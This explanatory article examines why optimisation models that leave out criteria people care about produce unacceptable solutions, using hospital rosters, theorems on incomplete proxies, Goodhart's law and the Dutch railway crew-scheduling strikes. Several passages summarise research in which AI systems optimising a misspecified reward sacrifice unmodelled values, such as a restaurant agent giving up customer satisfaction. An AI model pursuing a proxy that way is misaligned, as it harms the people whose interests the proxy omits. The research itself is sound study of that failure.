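# Omitted criteria in optimisation: why an optimal solution can be unacceptable, and how missing criteria are found

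## What does it mean for a model to omit a criterion?

Mathematical optimisation is a family of methods for choosing the best option from a set that is usually too large to search by hand. Hospitals use it to draw up staff rosters, and factories use it to plan production. Somebody writes a model, which states what may vary, what limits apply and how to score a result, and a program called a solver searches for the option with the best score. A criterion here means anything by which an affected person judges one solution better or worse than another, and the people affected by a roster usually have more criteria than the model includes. An omitted criterion is one that matters to someone affected but appears nowhere in the model. Those people may therefore refuse the solver's best solution.

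### The parts of a model

*Principles and Applications of Operations Research*, Rajgopal's handbook chapter for industrial engineers, gives a small example. A company makes gizmos and widgets. Each gizmo earns 10 dollars and each widget 9, and both use three scarce resources. The decision variables are the quantities the company controls, here the numbers of gizmos (G) and widgets (W) it makes next month. The objective function is the formula that scores each plan, here the profit 10G + 9W. The constraints are conditions that every plan must meet, whatever its score. For the first resource, the constraint is 0.7G + W ≤ 630, because a gizmo takes 0.7 units, a widget takes one, and the company has 630. The other two are G + (2/3)W ≤ 708 and 0.1G + 0.25W ≤ 135. The optimum is the best-scoring plan that meets all the constraints, here 540 gizmos and 252 widgets, for a profit of 7,668 dollars.

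In the model, no other plan within those limits earns more, but that doesn't establish that the company should make 540 gizmos. At the start of the project, Rajgopal's imaginary team chooses profit as its objective, but it may also want some stock in hand at the start of the following month, a stable workforce and a decent level of machine use. The finished model includes none of these, so a month of steady work and a week's layoff followed by a rush get the same score if both produce 540 gizmos and 252 widgets.

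Rajgopal defines a model as a "selective abstraction of reality". Some selection is unavoidable, because a model that included everything would take too long to build and be too complex to analyse. Leaving something out is therefore not in itself a mistake. The factory's model, for example, needs no term for the colour of its gizmos if nobody minds what colour they are.

### Four rosters

Suppose a hospital ward has to choose among four rosters that differ in cost and in how often a nurse works a late shift and then an early one the next morning. Researchers on shift work call this a quick return, meaning less than 11 hours between two shifts. Workers typically sleep 5.5 to 6.5 hours during a quick return instead of 7 to 8, as Djupedal, Harris and colleagues reported in *Effects of a work schedule with abated quick returns* (2024).

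| Roster | Cost (€) | Quick returns | Cost plus €100 per quick return (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,000 | 6 | 10,600 |
| B | 10,080 | 5 | 10,580 |
| C | 10,150 | 1 | 10,250 |
| D | 11,500 | 0 | 11,500 |

If the model includes only cost, the optimum is A. If avoiding one quick return is worth 100 euros to the ward, the last column gives the full costs, and C's is the lowest by a wide margin.

The result hardly depends on the exact figure of 100 euros, which people could dispute. C costs 150 euros more than A and has five fewer quick returns, so it is better than A if avoiding one quick return is worth more than 30 euros. C then remains the best roster until that value passes 1,350 euros, the extra cost of moving to D to remove the last quick return. The ward therefore needs to know only that quick returns matter, and very roughly how much.

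Below 30 euros the omission does not harm the choice, and two definitions from AI research differ on this case. AI researchers usually call the objective function a reward, and call it a proxy when it stands in for what people want but covers only part of it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) defines a reward as misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the order of preference that the true objective would give. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) defines a reward as misspecified when the resulting behaviour does not meet the user's expectations.

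When v = 20, roster A still has the lowest full cost, at 10,120 euros, so the cost-only model chooses the best roster and passes the outcome test. It fails the ordering test because it ranks B ahead of C, although the full cost is 10,180 euros for B and 10,170 for C. The outcome test checks the roster the nurses will work, but the ordering test gives earlier warning. If A becomes unworkable because someone is ill, the model chooses B next, although the ward would prefer C.

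### Faults that resemble an omission

Rosters go wrong for other reasons too, and the remedies differ. One reason is that a criterion has too little weight. If the true value of avoiding a quick return is still 100 euros, but the manager includes quick returns at only 10 euros each, A scores 10,060 and C 10,160, and the ward gets the same bad roster as before. Arithmetically, an omitted criterion has a weight of zero, so omission could be treated as the extreme case of too little weight. In practice the difference is large, because a nurse can see a weight of 10 euros in the formula and say that it is too low, whereas an omitted criterion has no number to dispute, and quite possibly nobody has collected the data.

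A criterion can also be included with the right weight but measured badly. Suppose the model charges the full 100 euros but counts quick returns only within a calendar week, so it omits a late shift on Sunday followed by an early one on Monday. If all six of A's quick returns run from Sunday to Monday, A scores 10,000 and is chosen again.

Wrong data is a more ordinary problem. If a clerk enters the cost of C as 10,650 instead of 10,150, its full cost comes out at 10,750 and the solver returns B. Correcting the record fixes this without asking anyone what they care about.

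The fault hardest to distinguish from omitting a criterion is omitting people whom the solution affects. This would happen if the staff list held only the permanent nurses, and C got down to its single quick return by giving eight more to agency nurses. The model would include everything the permanent nurses care about, properly weighted and measured. With the agency nurses counted as well, C would cost 11,050 euros, more than A or B if those two rosters give agency nurses no quick returns. The two faults can overlap. Agency nurses may have a criterion that nobody else on the ward has, such as finishing before the last train, and the model would then omit that criterion too. The distinction matters for the search because questioning the permanent nurses more carefully will not reveal the need to catch the last train; somebody first has to notice that the list leaves out the agency nurses.

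Published classifications draw these distinctions differently. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) sorts nine faulty rewards for simulated tasks into three classes. In misweighting, the reward includes the right criteria in the wrong proportions. In an ontological fault, it uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as average vehicle speed in place of commuting time. In a fault of scope, it measures the right thing over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion on to local streets. The Sunday-to-Monday gap is also a fault of scope in this scheme.

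Omission has no class of its own in this scheme. One of the nine rewards, for an epidemic policy, left out the political cost of restrictions, and Pan and colleagues classified it as ontological. The fit is awkward because the reward has no term for political cost, not even a poor one. The distinction matters because an analyst looking for bad measures will check whether each term in the formula captures what it should, and will miss an omitted criterion because it has no term to check.

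Whether a model omits a criterion has to be judged by the people its solution affects. *Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) describes misspecification as the gap between what the designer intended and what the designer implemented. That definition covers a term the designer forgot to write in, but not a criterion the designer never considered. For example, if the designer of a nurses' roster never thought about sleep, the model can carry out the designer's intention perfectly and the nurses can still refuse the roster.

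### Constraint or term of the objective?

Once somebody has identified a missing criterion, modellers can add it as a constraint or as part of the objective function. A constraint is appropriate if there is a limit that no saving would justify crossing. For example, a ward must have a qualified nurse on duty at night, however cheap the alternative. The criterion belongs in the objective function if people would accept a somewhat worse result on it in exchange for something else.

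Treating a criterion as a constraint when it belongs in the objective can be expensive. Banning quick returns leaves only roster D, which costs the ward 1,350 euros more than C and removes just one quick return. A limit of one quick return gives C. A limit of five gives B, even though B is not the best roster at any price per quick return, because A beats it at any price below 80 euros and C beats it at any price above 17.50. A limit of five also treats the first five quick returns as harmless and the sixth as intolerable, which probably doesn't match how nurses feel about them.

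Many countries entitle workers to at least 11 hours of rest between shifts, yet almost a quarter of European workers report shorter breaks, known as quick returns, every month, according to Djupedal and colleagues. They ran a randomised trial with 66 units of a Norwegian hospital and hoped to eliminate quick returns in half of them. Sickness absence, other staffing needs and unexpected shift swaps sometimes made this infeasible, so they settled for as few as possible. The average number of quick returns per worker over six months fell from 13.2 to 6.7 in those units, and from 13.2 to 12.0 in the others.

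Under an absolute ban, a solver would have had no roster to return in some of those weeks. With a stiff penalty in the objective function instead, it could still have returned the least bad one. The health gains in the trial were also modest, with a small improvement in insomnia and daytime sleepiness and none in work-related fatigue. This favours a penalty over a ban, but only weakly, because 552 workers answered the follow-up questionnaire, down from 1,314 at the start, and symptoms of insomnia do not measure how much people mind a schedule.

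Modellers often choose between objectives and constraints for convenience. Rajgopal writes that when there are several objectives, the simpler and most common approach is to keep one and turn the others into constraints with a minimum or maximum value. Hopkins, Brill and Wong (1981), in *Generating Alternative Solutions for Dynamic Programming Models of Water Resources Problems*, describe the reverse, turning a constraint into a penalty, as a standard technique for keeping the computation manageable. A constraint in a finished model is therefore poor evidence that anyone thought the limit absolute, since it may just have made the problem easier to solve.

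### Where the idea came from

The idea took shape among people who planned sewage works and land use for public authorities. Hopkins and colleagues trace one earlier hint to the mathematicians Bellman and Kalaba, who suggested in 1960 that a solution ranked below a model's best might solve the real problem better. They worried that a model only approximates a physical system, not that it leaves out what people want. Liebman (1976) came closer to the idea in *Some Simple-Minded Observations on the Role of Optimization in Public Systems Decision-Making*, and blamed "fuzzy constraints and vague multiple objectives" for the poor reception of formal optimisation in public planning.

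*The Use of Optimization Models in Public-Sector Planning* (Brill, 1979) may be the first clear statement of the problem of omitted criteria. Planners at the time already knew that cost was not the only objective, so they modelled several objectives at once. They computed the "noninferior" plans and set the rest aside as inferior. A plan is noninferior if no other plan is at least as good on every modelled objective and better on at least one. Brill objected that, because of "omitted elements", the best plan may be among the inferior ones.

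Suppose a fifth roster, E, costs 10,200 euros and contains two quick returns. C is cheaper and has fewer quick returns, so an analyst who models only those two criteria discards E. But if E keeps each nurse on the same weekdays every week and C does not, the ward may well prefer E. Adding a second objective to the model has not prevented this mistake, because the list of objectives is still incomplete. Brill concluded that planners should use models to generate alternatives for people to consider, rather than expect "the answer" from them.

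The terminology settled over the next three years. In *Methods for Generating Alternative Solutions to Water Resources Planning Problems* (July 1981), Chang, Brill and Hopkins wrote of "unmodeled issues" and said that a model usually lacks at least one objective. They gave no count to support "usually", and their own wastewater example was hypothetical. The report by Hopkins and colleagues, dated a month later, used the phrase "unmodeled objectives", which later appeared in the title of a journal article, *Genetic algorithm approaches for addressing unmodeled objectives in optimization problems* (2000).

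Brill, Chang and Hopkins (1982), in *Modeling to Generate Alternatives*, explained that issues may be left out of a model because they are qualitative, unknown, or unrevealed by the decision makers. On a ward, how well the people on a shift get along is qualitative. The staff may not notice that a new early shift starts before the first bus until someone has to take the bus to work. A manager who wants to keep two nurses apart may prefer not to put that in writing. Asking people what they want might reveal the first issue, but it will not reveal the second, because nobody has thought of it yet. It will reveal the third only if the manager is willing to answer.

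AI researchers later wrote of incomplete or misspecified objectives. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) gives the example of a robot whose designer, Alice, considered only terrain without lava when she wrote its reward. Because the reward does not include lava, the robot drives straight through it on terrain that has some, and is destroyed. A reward that penalised lava would have produced the same behaviour in every environment Alice had considered, so further testing in those environments could not have revealed the omission.

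## Why does optimisation tend to sacrifice what the model leaves out?

Optimisation often does worse on an omitted criterion than chance would, because that criterion competes with a modelled one for something scarce, such as money, staff or hours. Chance would give a ward a middling number of quick returns, for example, but optimisation that ignores them will often give it more. The model has no penalty for giving up some of the omitted criterion, and whatever this frees can raise the score. In the four-roster example, minimising cost alone added five quick returns to save 150 euros, and it would have added them to save one cent. A manager drawing up the roster by hand might also have made the change to save 150 euros, but would probably not have searched for a one-cent saving.

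The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system optimises a function of many variables and the objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. Russell offered this as a remark, without a proof, and it doesn't specify when this happens or how much harm follows. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, used a model to answer much of both questions.

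### Two theorems

The model describes the state of the world by L numbers, one for each criterion that people care about. Utility, the overall value of a state to those people, rises with every criterion. A cost function, which measures how much of a scarce resource a state uses, also rises with every criterion, and a state is feasible only if its cost stays within a fixed limit. Each criterion has a lower bound. The proxy objective depends on only J of the L criteria (J < L) and rises with each of those. The optimiser starts at some state and moves through feasible states towards the highest proxy score.

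If this process settles at some state, every omitted criterion is at its lower bound there (Theorem 1). If one were still above its lower bound, lowering it slightly would free some of the resource, which the optimiser could use to raise a criterion in the proxy. The new state would be feasible and would score higher, so the process can't have settled at the old one. This holds at any exchange rate, because even giving up ten units of the omitted criterion for a thousandth of a unit of a modelled one raises the score.

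Theorem 1 does not show that anyone is worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the end state "may not even be suboptimal". Suppose utility is x + y, where neither criterion can go below zero and their sum can be at most 10. If the proxy is x alone, the optimiser ends at x = 10 and y = 0. The omitted criterion is at its lowest value, yet utility is 10, the highest possible. Each unit taken from y adds one unit to x, so the trade does not reduce utility.

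Theorem 2 gives a condition that rules such cases out. For every level of utility, the set of states that satisfy the cost constraint and reach at least that level, ignoring the lower bounds, must be compact. Compact means that the set includes its own boundary and does not extend infinitely far, so a large enough change in any direction leads to a state that either violates the cost constraint or is worse than the chosen level. According to the theorem, this condition holds exactly when optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility down to any given level, provided that the lower bound of an omitted criterion is low enough.

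The example with x + y at most 10 fails the condition. The states (10, 0), (1,000, −990) and (1,000,000, −999,990) all satisfy the constraint and have a utility of 10, so the set of states with a utility of at least 8 is unbounded.

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example that meets the condition. Utility is again x + y, but the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. Each further unit of x uses up twice as much of the limit as the one before, and x can never pass 4.32, however far y falls. The best state has both criteria at about 3.32, for a utility of 6.64. If the proxy is x alone and the lower bounds are zero, the optimiser ends at about (4.25, 0), with a utility of 4.25. If y can fall to −10, the optimiser lowers y by ten more units to gain about 0.07 of x, and ends at about (4.32, −10), with a utility of −5.68.

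One of Neth's two objections to resting the case on Theorem 2 is that the lower bounds may prevent the harm. With both bounds at zero, optimising x lowers utility from 6 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (3, 3), but raises it from 4 to 4.25 for someone who starts at (2, 2). Some omitted criteria have a mild worst case. For example, if all the nurses live within a mile of the hospital, no roster can make their journey to work very bad.

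Neth also objects that the condition excludes any utility function with a floor. One can replace x + y with a formula that ranks all the states in the same order but always gives a number between 0 and 1. People's preferences are unchanged, and the optimiser ends in the same corner. But every feasible state now has a utility above zero, and the set of feasible states is unbounded if one ignores the lower bounds, so the condition fails. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't cover this case, even though the omission clearly does harm.

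Neth prefers to start from a simpler assumption, that in the best feasible states at least one omitted criterion is above its minimum. Where this is true, Theorem 1 shows that the optimiser cannot settle at a best state. This conclusion is weaker, because people can fall short of the best and still be better off than before. But the assumption is also much weaker, and it probably holds for most wards, where few people would think the ideal roster has the worst possible value on everything the model left out.

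### A content feed in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a system that recommends posts or videos. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. The model represents limited user attention and screen space by capping the sum of the squares of the four values at 100. Revenue is easy to measure but well-being is extremely hard, so the designers build a proxy from revenue and engagement quality alone.

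Suppose that the feed starts with a chronological ranking, which is strong on diversity and well-being, at (2, 2, 6.78, 6.78). The lower bounds are zero, since under this constraint a value of −3 would use as much of the resource as a value of 3. If the optimiser raises revenue and engagement in step and lowers the other two in step, it passes through these states:

| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | Utility |
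|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.78 | 4.0 | 17.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 6.78 | 2 | 13.6 | 17.6 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimising the incomplete proxy helps at first. Because the constraint counts squares, raising revenue from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of the resource, while cutting diversity from 7 to 6 frees 13. Past the even split, raising revenue uses more of the resource than an equal cut in diversity frees. Between the last two rows, revenue and engagement gain only 0.29 each, while diversity and well-being lose 2 each.

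Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a criterion's sensitivity as the utility it adds per unit of resource. They prove that if the proxy contains the criteria with the highest sensitivity at the start, small enough improvements in the proxy also improve utility. The proof assumes that the optimiser lowers an omitted criterion only to put the freed resource into the proxy. Without that assumption, the optimiser could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue at the first step, so an early gain in utility would not be guaranteed.

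If the designers had instead optimised diversity and well-being from the same starting point, utility would have fallen from 17.6 to 14.1 without rising first. Including all four criteria works much better, even with poor weights. If the proxy gives diversity and well-being half their proper weight, the optimum has a utility of 19.0. At three-tenths, utility is 17.6, the same as at the start, and at a tenth it is 15.5. Most of the damage in this example therefore comes from giving a criterion little or no weight.

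That tolerance depends on the curved constraint. With a straight one, a weight that is somewhat too low can do as much damage as an omission. In another of Neth's examples, utility is x + 2y, x and y are at least 0, and x + y is at most 5. If the proxy is x + 0.9y, the optimum is (5, 0), with a utility of 5. If it is x + 1.1y, the optimum is (0, 5), with a utility of 10.

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) prove a general result of this kind in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*. For any state that is noninferior, in Brill's sense, when all the criteria are counted, some proxy that rises with every criterion has its optimum at exactly that state, however little people like it. In their example, a restaurant's AI agent values both how many meals it serves and customer satisfaction, and may still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The theorem shows that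 such proxies exist but gives no estimate of how often a designer would write one, and the figures for the content feed suggest that a rough guess at the weights can be good enough.

### Paying for part of a job

Economists had studied the same problem in people thirty years earlier. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) discussed a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills tested. Similarly, piece rates can lead factory workers to sacrifice quality for output or to neglect shared machines.

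Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a homeowner who hires a builder. The builder divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things such as courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner cannot. An hour on either takes the same effort, and the builder is content to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. The job is worth nothing to the homeowner if the builder gives no attention to the unmeasured part. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that the best contract in their model is then a fixed wage, with no bonus for punctuality. On a fixed wage, the builder doesn't mind how the hours are divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. With any bonus for punctuality, however small, the builder puts all the hours into finishing on time. The proof of Theorem 1 uses the same step.

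The conclusion changes if the tasks help each other. Ignoring the risk of an unlucky test result, the model's best bonus rate for the teacher is B₁ − kB₂. B₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, B₂ is the value of a little more effort on higher-order thinking, and k is the amount by which effort on thinking falls when effort on basic skills rises by one unit. If B₁ and B₂ are both 1 and k is 0.5, the best rate is 0.5. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, so that k is −0.5, the rate rises to 1.5. If k is above 1, with B₁ and B₂ still equal to 1, the rate is negative and the school would do best to penalise good test results.

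Holmstrom and Milgrom cite indirect evidence. Studies of electronics firms had found that the firms tended to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when each person's sales were hard to measure. In fast food, franchise holders kept at least 90% of their sales revenue, while managers of restaurants owned by the same chains typically had no explicit incentive pay. Both patterns fit a model in which owners hold back incentives to protect what they can't measure, but neither shows directly that the incentives would have done damage.

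Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that teachers will do some unmeasured teaching without extra pay because they take some pleasure in the work. A solver has no comparable motive to meet criteria that its model leaves out.

### When omission does no harm

If an omitted criterion doesn't compete with anything in the model, optimising doesn't push it in any direction, and it can land anywhere in its range. Suppose a nurse's weekday off can fall on any of five days without changing the objective value. If the solver's choice amounts to a random draw, a nurse who wants Tuesdays off has a one-in-five chance of getting them. This is milder than what happens with quick returns, which can improve the objective value. It can still seriously disrupt a stable routine, because people's existing arrangements are seldom random. If ten nurses have each settled over the years on the day that suits them, the chance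 that a fresh draw leaves all ten days unchanged is about one in ten million.

Omitting a criterion can be harmless if it improves along with the criteria in the model. A shorter delivery route saves fuel and gets the driver home earlier, so a firm that models only fuel will tend to shorten the driver's day as well. An omission can also be harmless when criteria compete, if the proxy includes the one that matters more. For example, if utility is x + 2y and x + y is at most 5, maximising y alone gives the highest possible utility, with x at its minimum.

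Stopping early can also help, as the second row of the content-feed table shows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) reaches a similar result for AI systems with a fixed objective that scores outcomes and matches people's wishes only imperfectly. Under the paper's conditions, a sufficiently capable system causes a catastrophe, but limiting its capability by the right amount prevents this and still gives valuable results. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, as in the paper's example of an untrained humanoid robot that falls over.

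It is hard to know how much to optimise. In the content-feed table, the proxy score rises in every row, so it doesn't show where utility peaks. To know that they had gone too far, the designers would have to look at diversity or well-being, which they left out because they were hard to measure.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

A manager might defend an incomplete model because its scores have agreed well with what the staff wanted. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) examine how far such agreement can be trusted in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In their model, the measure equals the true goal plus an error that is mostly independent of the goal. They keep only the options that score highest on the measure and ask how well those options meet the true goal.

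Whether stricter selection on a measure keeps improving the goal depends on how often the measure has very large errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, large ones are so rare that the goal keeps improving. If the goal has a maximum and the errors follow a power law, under which huge errors are rare but not negligible, the highest scores come mostly from error. The average value of the goal then rises at first and later falls, until it is no better than under random choice. If exceptional values of the goal are more common than exceptional errors, the measure becomes more reliable as selection gets stricter.

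El-Mhamdi and Hoang give a rough limit on how selective one can safely be when a measure's errors have heavy tails. If the measure has a correlation of 0.9 with the goal, narrowing the choice to less than the top 49% of options can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and safely selecting the top 1% requires 0.99995. A solver is far more selective than that. By the same formula, safely picking the single best of a million rosters would require a correlation within a trillionth of 1.

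El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation algorithm, using a measure that had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal but underestimated how addictive the content would be. The version with the highest measure scored 986 on the goal, while the best available version scored 56,539. The measure included addictiveness but estimated it wrongly, so this was not an omission, but the correlation would have falsely reassured the designers in the same way.

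*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) has a similar result for language models trained on a reward estimated from human judgements. The paper treats that reward as a mixture of an answer's true acceptability and a spurious component. In a simple example, optimising the reward lowers the share of acceptable answers, even though the reward looked predictive during training.

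An omitted criterion violates the assumption that the error is independent of the goal. If a ward wants low cost and a stable routine but the model scores only cost, the error is the value of the routine with its sign reversed. The error therefore depends on part of the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that such dependence can make optimisation much more harmful. In one construction, large errors are most common among the worst options, and the goal falls without limit as the measure rises, even though the average error is zero.

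Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the goal and the error are independent. They find that dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect as long as extreme values of both are rare enough. They also give an example in which only the error has a heavy tail and optimising too far does harm. On a ward, a heavy tail would mean that a few possible rosters are extraordinarily bad for people's routines but score well in the model. A manager who has compared scores with staff satisfaction on a few dozen past rosters has probably never seen one.

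## What did optimised work schedules leave out?

In 2001, train drivers and conductors in the Netherlands went on strike to stop work schedules that an optimiser had helped to produce. Their employer, Netherlands Railways (NS), is the main Dutch passenger operator. At the time it ran about 5,000 trains each workday, with more than 6,500 drivers and conductors at 29 depots. *Reinventing Crew Scheduling at Netherlands Railways* (Abbink, Fischetti and colleagues, 2004) describes the dispute and the schedules that ended it. Four of its five authors worked for NS or firms involved in the project, and the paper presents the project as a success. Reports from the time by Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, add less flattering details.

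### The Church Circles

NS management wanted fewer delays. If a driver arrives on a late train and has to take out another, the second train leaves late too. Under the new rules, drivers and conductors would therefore work on fewer routes and would in principle change trains only at their meal break. Management also expected crews to serve passengers better if they knew the local conditions. People called the rules the "Church Circles", after a Dutch expression for a short trip round the neighbourhood. NS generated the duties (a duty is one person's work for one day) with TURNI, a crew-scheduling program it had used since 2000.

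The unions had helped develop the rules, and nothing seemed likely to prevent their introduction. But the crews turned against the rules in early 2001, when the details became clear. Their main complaint was monotony. Conductors also objected to the way the rules divided the unpleasant work. Passenger aggression was concentrated on certain lines, mostly in the urban west of the country, and only a few depots would now serve them. The depot in The Hague, for example, would do all the work on the line through Zoetermeer, which was one of the worst for aggression.

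Variety and a fair division of work between depots were both omitted criteria. NS management had already traded variety for punctuality when it wrote rules requiring fewer routes per person, and TURNI then applied that trade-off to the whole network. This differs somewhat from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, in which the trade-off arises during optimisation, because sacrificing something the proxy leaves out improves the proxy score.

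In mid-March, union members rejected a reorganisation plan that included the new duties. *Rail unions threaten strikes as arbitration fails* (Eurofound, 2001) reports that an arbitration committee recommended postponing them and NS refused. Eurofound later reported that strikes brought the railways to a standstill in the first half of April and that the parties reached an agreement on 23 April. Under the agreement, the Church Circles would start on 10 June as planned, but the works council, which represents the employees, could develop an alternative. If management rejected it, binding arbitration would settle the matter.

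Monotony and aggression may not fully explain the refusal. Abbink and colleagues report that crews also suspected management of secretly planning to privatise unprofitable lines. In a survey cited by Eurofound, 85% of staff no longer had confidence in management's policy, and employees blamed that policy for a lack of investment in equipment and recruitment. Employees with so little trust in management might have refused even a good schedule.

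The new duties also started under poor conditions. Eurofound's *New roster introduced at Dutch Railways despite rejection by largest union* (2001) reports that lines closed every day in June for lack of trains and staff. The works council estimated absence among operational staff at 25% to 30%, and management at closer to 15%. Some of this may have been a reaction to the duties, but the unions had complained about ageing equipment from the start.

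### How the crews' complaints became rules

The works council hired two consulting firms, one with experience of social and political conflicts and one with expertise in logistics. Everyone agreed that crews would reject any plan drawn up by experts alone. In the first months, the project team talked with 700 people from all the depots. They raised many problems, but the request for more variety came up in every discussion. Those requests are better evidence than the strikes that crews cared about variety, although by then newspapers had been covering the issue for months.

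The team then picked 300 employees at random and divided them into four groups of 75, which met several times for two-day working conferences. Random selection made sense because involving union representatives in developing the Church Circles had not prevented the revolt, and because opinions among the crews differed by job, age and depot.

While the conferences met, analysts translated the participants' preferences into settings for TURNI, ran it hundreds of times, and brought the results back for discussion. They compared the scenarios on the number of duties, which measured efficiency, and on the number of changes between trains, which measured exposure to delays. For variety, they counted the routes and types of train at each depot. The participants could see how a proposal would affect these measures before they argued for it. The suggestions gradually merged into five alternatives,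 and in May 2002 the works council chose one called "Sharing Sweet and Sour". Management accepted it after long negotiations over the details, during which TURNI was again used to calculate the effect of each setting.

The "sweet" work was on varied routes and Intercity trains, and the "sour" work was on old trains and lines with a lot of aggression. The rules set a minimum number of routes for each depot and a maximum share of work on lines with a lot of aggression. They also limited how unequal these shares could be across depots, as measured by the standard deviation. Crews from other depots took over some of the work on the Zoetermeer line, though The Hague kept most of it. Some depots were worse off, because they now faced aggression they had previously avoided or had less sweet work than before. Abbink and colleagues write that the plan appealed to solidarity among the depots.

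### A formula for variety

A solver cannot act on a request for more variety. The project team therefore divided the network into routes and defined a score for each duty, called repetition-in-duty (RID):

RID = number of routes in the duty ÷ number of different routes in the duty

The numerator includes a route each time the crew member travels it, so a duty of 12 route legs over 4 different routes scores 3.0, and one of 12 legs up and down a single route scores 12. The average score had to stay below 2.7 over all duties and below 3.0 at each depot.

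TURNI could handle this ratio because it works in two alternating steps. It generates candidate duties, typically several million in a run, and selects a set of them that covers every train trip at the lowest cost. The main cost is the number of duties. Each candidate has a fixed RID before the selection step, so the solver can treat it like any other number. Let x be 1 for each duty that it selects and 0 for the rest. For each depot, the limit then becomes:

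sum of (RID − 3.0) × x over the depot's candidate duties ≤ 0

Abbink and colleagues give a constraint of this form for the average length of duties. If a depot has three duties that score 2.5, 2.5 and 3.8, subtracting 3 from each score and adding the results gives −0.5 − 0.5 + 0.8 = −0.2, and the depot passes. A fourth duty with a score of 3.4 would raise the sum to 0.2, and TURNI would have to search for another combination.

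The formula is itself a proxy for what the crews wanted. It measures variety within a day, so a driver who covers the same four routes every day for a year can have an excellent score. The score also depends on how many legs fit into a day. A duty of 4 long legs over 2 routes scores 2.0, better than the 3.0 for 12 short legs over 4 routes, even though it covers fewer routes. Because the limits apply to averages, a depot can give somebody a duty with an RID of 6.0 if four other duties score 2.0.

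Planners could hardly have met such rules by hand without wasting staff time. In one run, TURNI had to cover 14,678 trips by drivers on a typical Tuesday, and it took nearly 15 hours to find its best solution, which had 965 duties. The same program had generated the duties under the Church Circles, so a better solver can't be why crews accepted the new ones. The criteria had changed, but crews had also helped to shape the plan through a new way of choosing those criteria, and they may have accepted it partly for that reason.

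### Savings and later complaints

NS introduced the new rules on 15 December 2002. Abbink and colleagues compared the 2004 timetable with the 2003 one and report a saving of 1.2% in personnel costs, or 4.8 million dollars a year. The amount of work rose by 3.2%, but TURNI needed only 1.2% more duties to cover it, an initial saving of about 2%, or more than 7 million dollars. Management gave up part of this saving to make the schedules more acceptable to the crews, which reduced it to 1.2%.

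The new rules had come into force with the 2003 timetable, so this figure appears to compare two years under the same rules. It does not show whether those rules cost more or less than the Church Circles. Management gave back more than 2 million dollars a year, which is a better indication of what it would pay for acceptance.

The Church Circles had restricted variety for the sake of punctuality, yet punctuality rose from about 80% to about 85% after the change. Abbink and colleagues attribute the rise partly to new trains and better track maintenance, and partly to the crews' improved motivation. Traffic controllers were less happy, because the more complicated duties were harder to reconstruct after a serious disruption.

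For the 2005 schedules, NS saved more by cutting the time crews were allowed for changing trains from 25 minutes to 20. From its analysis, it expected only a minor loss of punctuality. But within a year of April 2008, when performance had dropped, crews complained publicly that the transfer times were too short and partly to blame. Abbink recalls in *Crew Management in Passenger Rail Transport* that management then lengthened them.

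The complaint about variety returned in 2016. Drivers and conductors stopped work at Amsterdam Central station because they feared the next timetable would bring back the Church Circles. NS denied that it was reintroducing fixed routes but conceded that the work lacked variety, according to NL Times' *NS promises more work variety for train drivers, conductors* (2016). In December one of the unions called a strike. Its members said they often had to travel the same routes because there were fewer Intercity trains and more stopping trains, Scully reported in *NS reduced service due to strike*. NS replied that it had already added hundreds of services a week to their duties to vary the work. A court banned the strike on public safety grounds, according to DutchNews' *Court bans train drivers strike on public safety grounds* (2016). Evidently, a rule about variety can be in place for years without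 settling the matter, because the timetable it applies to changes.

The Sharing Sweet and Sour rules were still in use in 2022, when *Operational Railway Crew Scheduling with Equity Concerns* (van Rossum, Dollevoet and Huisman, 2022) identified two gaps in them. NS applied the rules when it drew up the annual plan but did not enforce them when it revised the duties each week. The rules also applied to whole depots, so they did not guarantee any individual a fair share.

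To see how much this second gap mattered, van Rossum and colleagues simulated seven weeks of work for the 219 conductors at Utrecht, the largest depot. They set three limits for each conductor. In the first run the program ignored these limits when assigning duties, and in the second it steered each conductor towards them. If a conductor's share of attractive work so far was x and the minimum was L, the program added a bonus of 3,000 × (L − x) / L for giving that conductor more. With a minimum of 30%, the bonus was 600 for a conductor at 24% and zero for one at 30%.

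| Limit for each conductor | Depot average | Conductors within the limit, without steering | Conductors within the limit, with steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average duty of at most 7.5 hours | 7.2 hours | 72% | 97% |
| At least 30% of time on attractive work, mainly Intercity trains | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| At most 18% of time on work with a higher risk of aggression | 16% | 65% | 76% |

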